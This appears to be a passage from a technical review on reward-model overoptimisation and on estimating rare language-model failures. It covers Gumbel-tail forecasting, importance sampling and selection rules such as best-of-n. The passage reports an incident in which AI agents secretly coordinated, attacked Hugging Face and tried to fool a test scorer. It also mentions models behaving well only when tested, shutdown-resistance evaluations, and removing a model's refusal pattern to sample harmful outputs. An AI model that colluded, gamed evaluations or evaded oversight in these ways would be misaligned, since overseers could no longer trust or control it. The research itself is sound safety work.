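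If the manufacturer then recalls the kettle and one customer in a thousand asks about it, the second assistant's failure rate rises a thousandfold with no change to the model, while the first assistant's rate stays the same. Customers also can't protect themselves by asking the second assistant again, because it will repeat the promise.

Clustering also weakens the evidence from tests. Suppose the 10,000 test outputs consist of 100 replies to each of 100 requests. For a fault like the second assistant's, the extra replies to each request add no information, so the developer has in effect run only 100 tests. By the rule of three, the fault could still affect up to 3% of requests, or 30 million in a billion. Bay and Yearick similarly argued that repeated attempts at the same few maths problems are a poor substitute for more problems.

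A period without failures is also less reassuring when failures come in bursts. A service that averages one independent failure a day will almost certainly have one within a month. If failures come a hundred at a time, on one day in a hundred, the average is the same, but there's a 74% chance of none in the first 30 days.

An incident in July 2026 departed much further from independence. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

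The agents had much in common. In the main set of records that METR examined, 1,074 of the 1,196 agents ran on the same internal OpenAI model. Those that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task by mistake. Once the agents were in contact, they also influenced each other and reached goals they couldn't have reached alone. Multiplying the failure rate of a single isolated agent by the number of agents would not have predicted this.

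The incident is evidence that many agents can fail together, but it does not establish that a reward model error was the cause. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose during training. The agents were trying to fool the hacking test's automated scorer, and something other than a reward model error could have made them willing to do so.

### Harms that add up and harms that must not happen once

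For many failures, the total harm is roughly the sum of the individual harms. If a wrong answer about a repair costs a company $50 on average, a thousand of them cost $50,000, and the company can weigh that against the assistant's benefits. To do this, it mainly needs to measure the average failure rate. Clustering doesn't change the expected total, although a thousand complaints in one afternoon may be harder to handle than a thousand over a year.

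Other failures are so serious that one is too many, such as giving someone working instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands of people. For these, the developer needs to know the chance of at least one failure. Keeping it below 1% over a billion independent outputs requires a failure rate below one in 100 billion. Showing this by testing alone would take about 300 billion tests without a single failure.

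Selection can quickly use up that safety margin. If an exploit has a base probability of one in 100 billion and the reward model scores it highest, the chance that it appears somewhere in a billion outputs is 1% without selection and 63% with best-of-100.

Training may not remove such behaviours either. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that a system may handle many more inputs in deployment than in training. A behaviour that is too rare to appear in training, and so is never penalised, can still be likely to occur at least once in deployment. Developers therefore need a way to estimate probabilities too small to observe in ordinary tests.

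### Forecasting from elicitation probabilities

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures each test request's elicitation probability, the chance that a single sampled output shows a specified behaviour. This gives more information than an ordinary test, which records only whether one output failed. If a model complies with a dangerous request one time in 1,000, an ordinary test will probably record the request as safe, but its elicitation probability is 0.1%.

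The method works for any behaviour that someone can recognise in an output, whatever caused it. It can forecast how often an assistant will make false promises, but it can't show whether the reward model caused them. A developer could investigate that by comparing the elicitation probabilities before and after optimisation.

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities for a deployment of N requests. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among them. The behaviour frequency is the share of requests whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each request once:

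1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_N)

Here p₁ is the elicitation probability of the first request, and so on. Aggregate risk can be high even if no single request is very risky. With 1,000 requests that each have an elicitation probability of 0.1%, the worst-query risk is 0.1% but the aggregate risk is 63%.

A small test set probably won't include the riskiest request in a large deployment, so the researchers have to extrapolate. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random draws approximately follows one of three types of distribution. The researchers assume that, on a suitable scale, the maximum of the elicitation probabilities follows the Gumbel type. The chance of exceeding a high value then falls exponentially as that value rises, so the logarithm of the chance falls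 linearly.

They call their procedure the Gumbel-tail method:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test request.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p). A probability of 0.0001 gives a score of −2.22, 0.01 gives −1.53 and 0.5 gives 0.37.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, note the share of test requests that score at least as high. With 1,000 test requests, this is 1/1,000 for the highest score, 2/1,000 for the next and so on.
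4. Fit a straight line through the ten points: ln(share) = a × score + b. The slope a is negative, because higher scores are rarer.
5. To forecast the riskiest of N requests, set the share to 1/N and solve for the score, which gives −(ln N + b) / a.
6. Convert the score back into a probability: p = exp(−exp(−score)).

Suppose the line fitted to a test of 1,000 requests gives the riskiest 1% an elicitation probability of at least one in a million and the riskiest 0.1% a probability of at least one in 10,000. Each tenfold increase in N then multiplies −ln p by two-thirds. The table extends the line to larger deployments and gives the aggregate risk if the line holds over the whole range.

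| Requests (N) | Worst-query risk | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 12% |
| 1 million | 6.5% | 74% |
| 1 billion | 45% | almost 100% |

A developer who drew one output for each test request would almost certainly see no failures. But a billion requests would produce about 1,300 failures, and the riskiest request would fail nearly half the time.

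The case for a Gumbel distribution relies on an analogy rather than a proof. As developers train language models for longer, the models' prediction errors fall along a smooth power law. Jones and colleagues suggest that searching through more requests for the riskiest one is also a kind of optimisation and may follow a similar law. The accuracy of the method's predictions is a better argument for it than this analogy.

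To test it, the researchers used a language model to write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured the elicitation probabilities on two Claude models and their base models, then used small samples of the requests to forecast the worst-query risk in much larger samples. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

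Across all the sample sizes tested, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of more than a thousand on average. The largest misses came when the forecast and actual probabilities were both tiny, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did worse, with an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the risk, the more dangerous kind of error, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel-tail method.

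Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, such as a statement about how to make chlorine gas. A model can give the same information in many other words, so the true risk was higher than measured. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 outputs per request and checked for a keyword anywhere in the answer. The worst-query forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, but the elicitation probabilities were also much larger, which leaves less room for error on a logarithmic scale.

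The method also worked for behaviour nobody was trying to provoke. The researchers wrote about 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then gave a Claude model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or resisting shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by about 15% on average. But a model's answer to a multiple-choice question may not match what it would do in a real task.

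All these forecasts assume that test requests come from the same distribution as real ones. In a public service, this assumption fails when attackers adapt their requests to the model or customers start using it for something new. The kettle recall would also change the distribution of requests. The researchers suggest building test sets from past traffic or small trials, which helps only while future traffic resembles the past.

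The length of the extrapolation is another concern. The line is based on only ten points, and the experiments went at most three powers of ten beyond the test set, while going from 1,000 requests to a billion takes six. The forecasts also tended to be slightly too high, and the error grew as the extrapolation got longer.

If the service uses best-of-n, the developer should measure elicitation probabilities on the outputs the service returns. In the invented example, the riskiest of 100,000 requests has an elicitation probability of 1.7%. With 16 candidates and a reward model that scores the failure highest, the probability rises to 24%.

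### Sampling from an unsafe copy

Jones and colleagues relied mostly on fixed sentences because sampling thousands of outputs for every request takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues developed a way to estimate the probability of any harmful output with less compute.

The researchers first measured how much harmful behaviour ordinary tests miss. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests, with no special wording to get around the models' safeguards, and had an automated judge rate the outputs. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 random outputs per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful output. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

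Some of this increase may come from the judge's mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one harmless output in 10,000, it would flag at least one output for 63% of requests even if the model never misbehaved. The researchers acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. When failures are very rare, even a judge that is nearly always right can produce more false alarms than there are real failures.

Researchers have used importance sampling to estimate rare probabilities with fewer samples. They made an unsafe copy of the model, sampled outputs from the copy and corrected for how much more likely it was than the original to write them. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 outputs and the copy does so half the time. Among 500 outputs from the copy, about 250 are harmful. Each counts as only about 1/5,000 of an output, because the copy was about 5,000 times as likely to write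 it. Together they count as 0.05 of an output, and dividing by 500 gives the correct estimate of one in 10,000. With 500 outputs from the original model, there's a 95% chance of finding no harmful answer.

The researchers made the copy by changing the model's internal activity while it wrote. They compared this activity on harmful and harmless requests to find the pattern associated with refusing, then partly removed that pattern. If they removed too much, the copy wrote harmful answers that the original would almost never give, and a few samples with large weights could dominate the estimate. They therefore blended the copy with the original and chose the strength of the change automatically. The estimates generally matched those from brute-force sampling but needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many outputs.

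Rewording a request could also greatly change the estimated probability of a harmful answer. The researchers had another model, Grok-3, rephrase 309 of the requests 25 ways each, without trying to defeat any safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability that Phi-4 would answer harmfully was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest rewording.

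The highest of 25 risk estimates may be high partly by chance, but direct sampling confirmed that rewording a request can make a harmful answer more likely. With 100 outputs per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of a sample of the original requests, and to 61% when the researchers used the riskiest rewordings. Finding no harmful answers to one wording of a request is therefore weak evidence that other wordings are safe.

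Angell and colleagues then used the estimates for 30% of the reworded requests and accurately predicted the worst-query risk in the other 70%. This was an easier test than the one by Jones and colleagues. The second group was only a little over twice the size of the first, and because the split was random, most requests in it had close paraphrases in the first.

The method needs access to the model's weights, so a developer can use it on its own models but outside researchers usually can't. The experiments covered single replies from fairly small models that don't reason at length before answering. Extending the method to long conversations would require simulating how users respond.

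### Estimating failures that depend on rare inputs

Angell and colleagues consider failures that are rare because the model's outputs vary at random. A failure can also be rare because almost no input triggers it, as with the discontinued kettle. Wu and Hilton studied how to estimate the probability of this second kind, a task they call low probability estimation. They used models that always give their most likely output, so all the randomness comes from the input.

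"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tests methods for estimating how often a model will produce a particular next token on random inputs. It uses three very small language models and eight ways of generating the inputs, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of computer code. The chosen tokens had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, measured by running each model on more than 4 billion inputs. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to give a useful estimate.

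Importance sampling did best. Here it meant searching for inputs that trigger the rare output, then correcting for how unlikely those inputs were. This approach fails if the search can't find a trigger, and some triggers may be practically impossible to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which scrambles an input into a code. Nobody could work backwards from a particular code to an input that produces it, yet the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

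They also tried extrapolating from the model's internal activity, without finding any input that triggers the rare output. The best version recorded the activity on about 65,000 inputs and split each record into two parts. It then combined every first part with every second part to make more than 4 billion artificial records, and used these to estimate the probability of the rare output. This method beat ordinary sampling but not importance sampling. It assumes that the two parts vary independently, which may be false.

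Wu and Hilton hope that such methods could eventually detect a model that recognises when it is being tested and behaves well only then. Ordinary test sets would not show how such a model behaves in real use. They suggest estimating the failure probability over a range of inputs wide enough to include anything the model might meet in deployment. Their experiments fall far short of this, covering only single tokens and inputs made of independently chosen words.

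Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, retested these methods on small models and added one of their own. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no triggers and gave an estimate of zero. Recombining parts of the models' internal activity avoided zeros but tended to overestimate.

One method estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of more common ones. It starts with a set of internal states, keeps those closest to producing the target output, makes slightly altered copies of them and repeats. If each round keeps one state in ten, nine rounds reach an event with a probability of one in a billion. The estimate is biased if the altered copies don't resemble states that real inputs would produce.

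The best method depended on how heavily each kind of mistake was penalised. When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method did better on two of the three models and nearly tied on the other. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the recombination method could win because its estimates tended to be too high. That bias is useful when a single failure would be catastrophic, but for failures whose harms add up, it could lead a developer to spend money on a negligible problem.

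## Selection rules that limit overoptimisation

Best-of-n returns the highest-scored candidate even when its score is implausibly high. A developer can change that rule without retraining the reward model or the policy. The simplest change is to draw fewer candidates. Other rules still draw many candidates but favour the top score less strongly, or lower the scores that look least reliable. All of these changes reduce the harm from wrong scores but lose some of the benefit of accurate ones.

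### Finding the best number of candidates

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) study how average true reward changes with n, the number of candidates. They replace each score with its percentile among the base policy's outputs, written as a number u between 0 and 1, which doesn't affect which candidate wins. The winner falls below percentile u only if all n candidates do, which happens with probability u^n.

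Their main theorem is that average true reward either moves in one direction as n grows or reverses direction exactly once. The theorem covers any selection rule with a single adjustable setting, provided that turning the setting up always shifts probability from lower-scored to higher-scored outputs and that true reward has an upper and a lower limit. Which pattern occurs depends on how true reward changes with the score at the two ends of the ranking.

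| Among the lowest-scored outputs, true reward | Among the highest-scored outputs, true reward | As n grows, average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rises with the score | Rises with the score | Keeps rising |
| Rises with the score | Falls as the score rises | Rises, then falls |
| Falls as the score rises | Rises with the score | Falls, then rises |
| Falls as the score rises | Falls as the score rises | Keeps falling |

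In the second case, the peak can lie below one candidate, and then even choosing between two candidates does harm.

The theorem is too strong as stated, because it sets no condition on how true reward varies between the two ends. Suppose outputs have a true reward of 1 if they score between the 50th and 99th percentiles or in the top 0.01%, and 0 otherwise. The average true reward is then 0.49 with one candidate, 0.90 with ten, 0.10 with 1,000 and almost 1 with 100,000, so it changes direction twice as candidates are added. The theorem holds if true reward, plotted against the score's percentile, changes direction at most once. That is a reasonable assumption for many reward models, but a developer would have to check it.

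To find the peak, Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm called HedgeTune. It needs a sample of outputs with both a proxy reward and a true reward. The true rewards could come from a stronger language model or from a reward model that is too expensive for everyday use. From this sample, the developer estimates r(u), the average true reward of outputs at percentile u. The algorithm then solves for the n at which the slope of average true reward is zero:

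∫ r(u) × (1 + n ln u) × u^(n−1) du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1

As an invented example, let true reward at score percentile u be r(u) = u − u^100, with u running from 0 to 1. True reward then rises almost in step with the score up to about the 95th percentile, and falls to zero at the top. Average true reward peaks at 0.82 with n = 10 candidates. With 100 candidates it is 0.49, the same as with one.

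The equation also holds at a minimum, so when true reward falls and then rises as n increases, solving the equation gives the worst possible n. Calculating average true reward at several values of n helps avoid this mistake, as well as similar mistakes when the curve turns more than once.

The number of labelled outputs also limits how large n can be before a developer can no longer detect faults in the reward model. Among 1,000 outputs chosen at random, about 50 score in the top 5%, which is enough to detect the collapse in this example. Only about one scores in the top 0.1%, so a developer could learn almost nothing from the same sample about a fault that begins to matter at n = 1,000. Labelling extra outputs from the top of the ranking would help.

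Using the same n for every request is also a compromise, because the best n varies between requests. Ten candidates might be too many for a question about a free repair and too few for one about opening hours.

### Choosing less sharply

Soft best-of-n draws n candidates and picks one at random, with higher-scored candidates more likely to be picked. Each candidate's chance is proportional to exp(λ × score), where λ is the inverse temperature. At λ = 0 every candidate has the same chance, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n.

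Suppose three candidates have proxy rewards of 2.0, 2.1 and 5.0 and true rewards of 1.0, 1.2 and −3. Best-of-n returns the third, the worst of them. With λ = 0.5, the three weights are exp(1.0) = 2.72, exp(1.05) = 2.86 and exp(2.5) = 12.18, which give chances of 15%, 16% and 69%. The expected true reward is:

0.15 × 1.0 + 0.16 × 1.2 + 0.69 × (−3) ≈ −1.7

This is better than −3 but still much worse than ignoring the scores. A uniform random choice would average −0.27.

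Softer selection does better when the proxy rewards are accurate for the worst outputs and wrong only for the highest-scoring ones. In a second set of three candidates, the proxy rewards are 0, 2 and 3 and the true rewards are 0, 3 and 1.

| Inverse temperature (λ) | Expected true reward, first set | Expected true reward, second set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (uniform choice) | −0.27 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | −1.71 | 1.54 |
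| 2 | −2.98 | 1.24 |
| Very large (best-of-n) | −3.00 | 1.00 |

In the second set, a moderate λ usually avoids the worthless candidate without always choosing the overrated one.

According to Khalaf and colleagues, sharper selection (a higher λ) helps as long as true reward and the score have a positive covariance, weighted by each output's current chance of being selected. The best λ is where this covariance reaches zero. In the first set, the covariance is negative even at λ = 0, so any use of the scores makes the result worse.

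They also introduce Best-of-Poisson, which still returns the top-scoring candidate but varies the number of candidates at random. For each request, the system draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one so that there is always at least one candidate, and runs best-of-n with the total. The average number of candidates is μ + 1. Since μ doesn't have to be a whole number, a developer can set a fractional average such as 1.5, which ordinary best-of-n doesn't allow.

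The main attraction of Best-of-Poisson is that it closely imitates the policy that does best under a KL penalty. When the scores are percentiles, the winner falls below percentile u with probability:

u × exp(−μ × (1 − u))

The factor u is the chance that the first candidate falls below u, and the exponential is the chance that all the extra candidates do. Khalaf and colleagues compared this distribution with the best possible policy at the same average proxy reward, and the KL divergences differed by less than 0.007 nats at every μ. A developer could use the method to preview the effect of different penalty weights without training a policy for each one.

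Best-of-Poisson is close to ideal only in how it trades off proxy reward against KL divergence, and it does not protect against errors in the proxy reward. In experiments, true reward rose and then fell as μ increased, as it did under best-of-n.

In one of those experiments, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt with a small language model and deliberately corrupted the highest scores. When the top 5% of scores were misleading, from around 50 candidates onwards, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n.

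They then tried all three rules on reward models with natural rather than planted errors. A gold reward model had scored 12,600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They used its preferences to train small proxy reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some runs with 25% label noise, and tested these models on 800 of the prompts. Where true reward rose and then fell, they could set each rule to reach the peak. Where the proxy conflicted with the gold model throughout, it was best to ignore the proxy's score.

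The experiment used the gold model's scores as the true rewards both to find the best settings and to judge the results, so it doesn't show how well the tuning works when its labels are wrong. Soft selection also helped a little in the robot test by Khattar and colleagues.

### Capping the strength of selection

Lowering n limits overoptimisation but also makes drawing a good output less likely. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) separate these effects in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, so a system can draw more candidates without selecting more strongly among them.

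The analysis depends on coverage, which measures how likely the base policy is to produce the outputs that a better policy would produce. The coverage number C is an output's probability under the better policy divided by its probability under the base policy, averaged over the better policy's outputs. A high C means that the base policy covers good outputs poorly. Suppose the base policy produces good replies 4% of the time, and the better policy produces only those replies, in the same proportions. Each good reply is then 25 times as likely under the better policy, so C is 25.

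The other quantity is the typical size of the reward error, ε, the square root of the average squared error on the base policy's outputs. Huang and colleagues show that best-of-n can fall short of the better policy for two reasons. It may draw too few candidates to include a good output, and this part of the shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to C/n. It may also choose an overrated output when there are too many candidates, and this part can grow as √n × ε.

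The √n comes from the n-fold cap, which limits the average squared error among the winners to n × ε², whose square root is √n × ε. On a quality scale from 0 to 1 with ε = 0.01, this allows a loss of up to 0.1 with 100 candidates and up to 1, the whole scale, with 10,000. Most reward models will do better than this worst case, but Huang and colleagues construct examples that come close to it.

They also prove that every selection method has cases in which it falls short by at least a quarter of √C × ε, which is 0.0125 in the example. Best-of-n can't always come close to this limit, even with the best choice of n. If a developer made the reward model's typical error 1,000 times smaller, the best guarantee for best-of-n would improve only about 100-fold.

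Huang and colleagues therefore propose a different rule, which they call inference-time pessimism:

1. Draw n candidates and score them.
2. Give each candidate a weight of (score − c) / w, or zero if its score is below c. Here w is a penalty weight that the developer chooses, and c is the cut-off that makes the weights average exactly 1.
3. Go through the candidates in turn, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

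If the system accepts none of the sampled outputs, the published algorithm returns one more random draw. In the main experiments, the researchers used best-of-n instead.

The rule approximates the policy with the highest average proxy reward after subtracting a penalty of w times the chi-squared divergence. This divergence is half the average, under the base policy, of (r − 1)², where r is the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one. Squaring penalises large increases in probability heavily. The squared term is 81 for an output that becomes ten times as likely and 1 for an output that becomes twice as likely.

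With percentile scores and w = 0.02, the cut-off settles at the 80th percentile when n is large. The weights rise linearly from 0 at the cut-off to 10 at the top, so no output can become more than about ten times as likely as it was under the base policy. A false refund promise with a base probability of one in 10,000 therefore has at most about a one in 1,000 chance of being returned, however many candidates the system draws, whereas best-of-10,000 would return it 63% of the time.

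For any fixed w, the guaranteed level of true reward doesn't fall as n grows. With the best w, this level matches the limit for all selection methods up to a constant factor. But the best w is about ε/√C, and a developer can't calculate ε or C without knowing something about true rewards. The guarantee is also only a minimum, so true reward can start above it and decline towards it as n increases.

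The rule needs roughly as many candidates as the range of the scores divided by w, apart from a logarithmic factor. Using the same accept-or-reject method to imitate a policy with a KL penalty can take a number of candidates exponential in that ratio. If the ratio is 10, the rule needs tens of candidates, while imitating the KL-penalised policy can take more than 20,000.

Huang and colleagues tested the rule on school maths problems (GSM8K), harder maths problems (MATH) and the maths and chemistry parts of a general knowledge test (MMLU). They used several small open policies and four reward models. With Phi-3-Mini as the policy, they compared the two methods using up to 8,192 candidates per question.

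The pessimistic rule helped most clearly on school maths with the weakest reward model, OASST. Best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with the base policy, while the pessimistic rule left it almost unchanged (a 0.9% gain). With the two largest reward models, best-of-n did slightly better on the same problems, gaining 12.1% and 13.1%, compared with 12.0% and 12.4% for the pessimistic rule.

The pessimistic rule had the higher average in eight of the 12 combinations of task and reward model, but the margins of error overlapped in every combination except school maths with OASST. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic rule, because the researchers chose the best w for it but fixed n at 8,192 for best-of-n. They suggest that questions with right and wrong answers leave little to gain, since their theory predicts that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is nearly optimal for such questions.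 Grading whole proofs might show a larger difference, but they haven't tested that.

### Average quality or win rate

Adam Block, one of the researchers behind the pessimistic rule, has since co-written two papers that question parts of the case for it. In the first, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) argue that average true reward is often the wrong goal. Developers usually compare chat models by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's output to another's. Labellers' comparisons also show only which output is better, so it's unclear what a true reward of 3.2 would mean.

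They also object to squared error as a measure of reward model quality, because doubling every score changes the squared error but not which candidate best-of-n returns. They instead use the fraction of pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly, which is 0.01 if it ranks 99% of pairs from the base policy correctly.

With these two changes, best-of-n with the right n has the best guarantee any method can have, apart from a logarithmic factor. Too large an n still causes overoptimisation. The possible loss in win rate grows roughly as n times the rate of wrong rankings, because of the n-fold cap.

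To prevent this, Sriraman and Block propose a much simpler rule than the pessimistic one. The system draws n candidates and picks one at random from a fixed top-scoring share, such as the top tenth. With that share, the rule is the same as ordinary best-of-n for ten candidates or fewer. Beyond ten, no output can become much more than ten times as likely as it was before selection, so extra candidates no longer strengthen the selection.

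The next table applies the rule to the earlier example, where true reward is u − u^100 and collapses among the very highest scores.

| Candidates (n) | True reward under best-of-n | True reward choosing from the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.85 |

The pessimistic rule with w = 0.02 reaches about 0.84 when n is large, so the two capped rules differ little here. Sriraman and Block prove that in some other cases the pessimistic rule loses far more win rate than their own rule does, even with the best w. Their paper is theoretical. They expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice where developers don't need protection against a large n.

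The guarantees are weak for reward models of ordinary accuracy. One of the failing reward models in Gui and colleagues' simulations ranked outputs wrongly at a rate of 0.17. At that rate, the bound on the loss in win rate passes 1 at six candidates, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. A win rate can't fall by more than 1, so the guarantee is uninformative from that point. Best-of-n may still work well with such a reward model, but its success would not follow from the theorem.

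Win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losing outputs are. An assistant can have a win rate of about 99% against the base policy even if the other 1% of its replies falsely promise a refund. Sriraman and Block acknowledge that a low rate of wrong rankings doesn't guarantee a high average true reward. Win rate is therefore a reasonable target for style and general helpfulness, but a poor one when a few outputs can do most of the harm.

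### Marking down unfamiliar outputs

The capped rules treat two outputs with the same score alike, even if one is an ordinary reply and the other is unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Other researchers have tried to tell such outputs apart.

*Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, regularised best-of-n. This rule adds a bonus to each candidate's score based on its average similarity to the other candidates. It measures similarity by converting each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. A reply unlike the others therefore needs a much higher original score to be chosen.

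An initial approach, a KL penalty for each candidate, rarely improved on best-of-n. One difficulty is that KL divergence treats "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" as completely different outputs, whereas a measure of meaning treats them as nearly the same.

Jinnai and colleagues tested their rule on general instructions and on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, using up to 128 candidates, and evaluated the outputs with a separate gold model. They report better results than best-of-n in a wide range of settings. The rule compares every candidate with every other, so 128 candidates require about 8,000 comparisons and 10,000 require about 50 million.

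Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, avoid these comparisons by training a small network to recognise familiar outputs. They consider the earlier pessimistic rule too conservative in practice, because it limits every departure from the base policy, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge it. Their evidence is that the rule rarely beat best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

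Their method, which they call caution, trains a second, smaller network to predict the activity an answer produces at one layer of the reward model. They train this predictor only on ordinary answers from the base policy, so it tends to predict badly when an answer is unusual. The system subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the proxy reward and returns the candidate with the highest result. Training the predictor requires no human labels, only prompts for the policy to answer.

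The method lowers the score of answers on which a predictor makes large errors. This reverses an older technique from reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for reaching situations in a game where a predictor makes large errors.

Yu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the policy and OASST as the main reward model, and varied the number of candidates, n, from 1 to 512. They trained the predictor on answers to school maths problems, then tested it on new problems of that kind and on two harder sets. Each table cell shows the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

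| Test | Reward model only | Reward model with caution | Caution only |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| Harder maths (MATH-500) | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| Mixed reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

On school maths, caution prevented most of the fall in accuracy and raised the peak by about three percentage points. The paper describes accuracy there as rising steadily with n, but its figures show a small decline from the peak.

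On both harder tests, the best rule returned the most familiar answer without using the reward model's score. The penalty for unfamiliar answers helped there mainly by outweighing a score that had become misleading. On mixed reasoning, the combined rule still lost more than seven points between its peak and 512 candidates, so the penalty was too weak to cancel the reward model's errors. A developer who kept the penalty weight that worked on school maths would have missed much of the possible gain.

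Part of the benefit may also come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer near the top of 1,000 candidates. The answer didn't state its result in the required form, and caution moved it down to 996th. In another, a short, correct answer in the required form rose from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the method favours answers in the expected format. This helps on a test with strict formatting rules, but it isn't the same as recognising correct reasoning.

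Further tests on school maths support the idea that the reward model's internal activity carries useful information. When the researchers trained the predictor to match a random network instead, accuracy at 512 candidates never passed 75%. Larger predictors had about half the prediction error of smaller ones but gave slightly lower final accuracy, apparently because they also predicted unusual answers well and so didn't flag them.

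The paper also proves that caution beats best-of-n in a simplified setting where true reward is a linear function of an answer's features, but it acknowledges that the proof needs strong assumptions.

### What the rules cost and what they miss

Every rule in this section has at least one setting whose best value depends on how wrong the reward model is. Finding the best n, λ or penalty weight therefore requires some true rewards, even when the rule uses only proxy scores. Most companies can afford 1,000 labels at the price Lambert gives for human judgements, but a developer needs new labels whenever the policy, the reward model or the mix of requests changes enough to change the best setting.

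These selection rules usually add little computation compared with drawing the candidates. Soft best-of-n and choosing from a top share add almost nothing, while Caution roughly doubles the computation needed to score each candidate. Generating candidates that are then discarded takes more computation. A system that draws 1,000 candidates and picks at random from the top 100 generates far more than it needs. In the example above, going from 100 candidates to 1,000 adds less than 0.01 to true reward.

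A cap also limits the benefit of a rare good output. Suppose only one in 1,000 solutions to a hard problem is right, and an accurate checker always gives right solutions the highest score. Best-of-1,000 returns a right solution 63% of the time, while choosing at random from the top tenth does so about 1% of the time. Caution can also reduce the chance of picking the right solution if that solution uses an uncommon method, because the predictor's error may be as large for it as for an exploit. These rules are therefore a poor fit for tasks with reliable automatic checks, where drawing many candidates helps most.

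None of these selection rules corrects an error on outputs that look ordinary. The support assistant's flat replies about the free repair are common in the base policy's outputs, which the predictor is trained on, and they resemble many of the other candidates, so neither caution nor a similarity bonus counts against them. With 100 candidates, the top-scoring tenth almost certainly consists entirely of flat replies. Comparing the scores of several reward models could reveal some errors, but models trained on the same labellers' choices may all score the flat reply higher. Soft selection can at best reduce the share of flat replies to the base policy's 50%, and only by ignoring the score completely. To get below that, the developer needs a score that ranks the hedged reply higher.

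## How far a better reward model helps

Training a larger reward model can make its scores more accurate, and Gao and colleagues found that larger models withstand more optimisation. Collecting more comparisons can also improve accuracy, but the true reward that can be reached grows very slowly with the number of comparisons.

### The return on more comparisons

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, analyse a simplified model in which a policy picks one response from a very large collection. Each response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given request with probability p, and the policy must choose a suitable one. The only information about the rewards comes from M pairwise comparisons, and the developer must choose the pairs before seeing any results.

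They prove that the policy's average true reward can exceed the base policy's by at most:

σ × √(2 × min(KL divergence, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The limit from KL divergence applies however good the data are. The base policy ignores the rewards, so the true rewards of its outputs follow the normal distribution. To raise the average, the optimised policy has to make high-reward responses more likely, which adds divergence. A standard inequality says that for any positive number t:

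gain ≤ KL / t + t × σ² / 2

The value of t that makes the right-hand side smallest gives the tightest limit, σ × √(2 × KL). With σ = 1 and a divergence of 8 nats, the best t is 4 and the limit is 8/4 + 4/2 = 4 points.

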